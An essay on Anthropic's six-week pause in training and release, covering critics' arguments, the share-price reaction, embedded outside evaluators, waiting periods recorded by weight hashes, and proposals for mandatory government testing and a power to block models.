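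Earlier in the year, Anthropic was less willing to act alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that when the company changed its safety policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". A six-week delay is compatible with that argument if Anthropic thought it could wait that long without falling too far behind. Amodei called the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's slowdown in the autumn may have made the delay easier for Anthropic to accept.

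Other critics objected to how little Anthropic had offered. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI. Even if all research halted during each 14-day wait, which it would not, the rule would delay that point by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. He finds it telling that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt it alone.

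Lifland is more positive about the 14 days, which he calls "non-negligible" and useful as practice. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks "very small", and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland, however, thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States' lead over China is too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

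A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) set out the arithmetic that might justify Amodei's position. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and only 60% with another company, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but the numbers depend on the assumptions that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals and that its stopping wouldn't make them more careful. Häggström and Mowshowitz have little reason to accept either. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that Anthropic lowers both percentages by making the race faster.

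### The share price as a test of sincerity

Anthropic's shares rose 7% at the opening on 30 November, according to Nolan, and about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to The Straits Times. The rise seems to count against Anthropic's claim that it was making a sacrifice. A company that gives up something valuable should become less valuable, but shareholders apparently thought Anthropic had become more valuable.

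But one morning's trading is weak evidence. The shares had closed at about $91.50 the trading day before, judging by the Straits Times' figures. They had fallen below $83 the previous week, so they had already gained more than 10% within days, before this announcement. Nolan also describes rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Amodei's assurance that no security incident lay behind the delay may have calmed some investors. Isolating the effect of the pause would require at least comparing the shares with those of other AI companies over the same hours.

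Even if the pause did cause the rise, investors may have approved of it because they expected fewer lawsuits or a better relationship with the government. Delaying a training run also postpones a large expense and may free some chips for paying customers. Investors may also have thought six weeks hardly mattered while Fable 5.2 and the other current models were still on sale.

The rise doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. He had to decide without knowing how the market would react, and a sensible precaution can be good for a company. But the rise does mean Anthropic can't cite its share price as proof of what the pause cost. As with Mythos Preview, a restriction that costs the company little is weak evidence of what it would do when safety is expensive. Amodei described the delays to release and internal use as "costly", and the cost will depend mainly on how long they last. Keeping the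 pause would be a real test of Anthropic's commitment to safety if a competitor started taking its customers with a better model while the classifiers still weren't ready.

One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway, which would make the training delay an ordinary gap in the schedule. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would expose so public a deception. That is plausible, but it means outsiders have to rely on an employee being willing to risk their job.

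### Embedded evaluators

As an alternative, Amodei proposes that AI companies embed outside evaluators. These evaluators have roughly the same access as an employee, so they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices and can examine a model during training. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in September, and by the end of November they included METR, the biological-risk specialists SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture.

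Someone with this access could settle the doubt about the training delay by checking the original schedule and how the chips were used in December. Evaluators could also check the limits on internal use, which customers cannot see. METR's figure for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress is an example of information outsiders could otherwise get only from the company.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a cryptographic hash of the model's weights to record when a waiting period begins. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff could use the model only for safety testing. The auditor could allow an exception in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already doing damage and the new one could help stop it.

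The hash proves which version the developer registered and when, but not that nobody used it early. The auditor would also need records of what staff did with the model to check that. Two weeks of tests may also miss faults that appear only when many copies of a model work together or when one copy works on a long task. annawang would therefore start with a 10-day wait and possibly extend it to as many as 90 days.

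The main objection to embedded evaluators is that they can observe a company but can't stop it. A bank supervisor has the legal powers of a government agency, while Anthropic invited its evaluators and has made no legal commitment to keep them. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to embarrass it. Outside investigators can also miss important information. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Jackson and Ford found the limits of that investigation more frightening than what it uncovered. Embedding evaluators also means more people could leak a model.

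### Mandatory tests and a power to block releases

Amodei wants Congress to make such checks compulsory. Anthropic had supported state laws that make companies publish their safety practices, but in June its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough. Under the November proposals, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models.

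Mandatory tests would replace Anthropic's private judgement of its classifiers with an outside tester's. The tester could say publicly whether the filters on a new model met a standard, and would apply the same standard to OpenAI and Google. Lifland supports both this proposal and embedded evaluators. As with OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, passing doesn't prove a model safe, though a company may present the result that way. Amodei tries to limit this by insisting that compliance should not protect a company from being sued if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that lawsuits alone give companies the wrong incentives.

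The most far-reaching proposal would let the government block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Including internal use fills the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because OpenAI could have kept running the same tests if the government had power only over sales.

The government had already used a power like this without clear rules in June, when its order forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so poor. He would still give the government the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own profits against the public's safety.

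Amodei and Lifland disagree about what the government should control. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers blocking models until their safety catches up with their abilities. According to Johnson, Amodei thinks this gives companies a reason to build safer technology, since a company that solves the safety problem can move on. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. Officials can count chips without deciding whether a model is safe, but such a limit holds back careful companies as much as careless ones.

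Amodei acknowledged in September that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules written to suit itself. Mandatory tests cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and a company that already has embedded evaluators could easily comply with a law requiring them. But the proposals would also bind Anthropic, and a power to stop internal training would cover work that its own release restrictions have never limited. Whether the law favoured Anthropic would depend on details such as which companies it covered and who wrote the tests.

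Any such law may also come late. In June, Amodei compared AI and government to two parties in *The Lord of the Rings*: the hobbits, who need help urgently, and Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. Until Congress acts, Anthropic can decide for itself that its classifiers are good enough and resume general release the same day.
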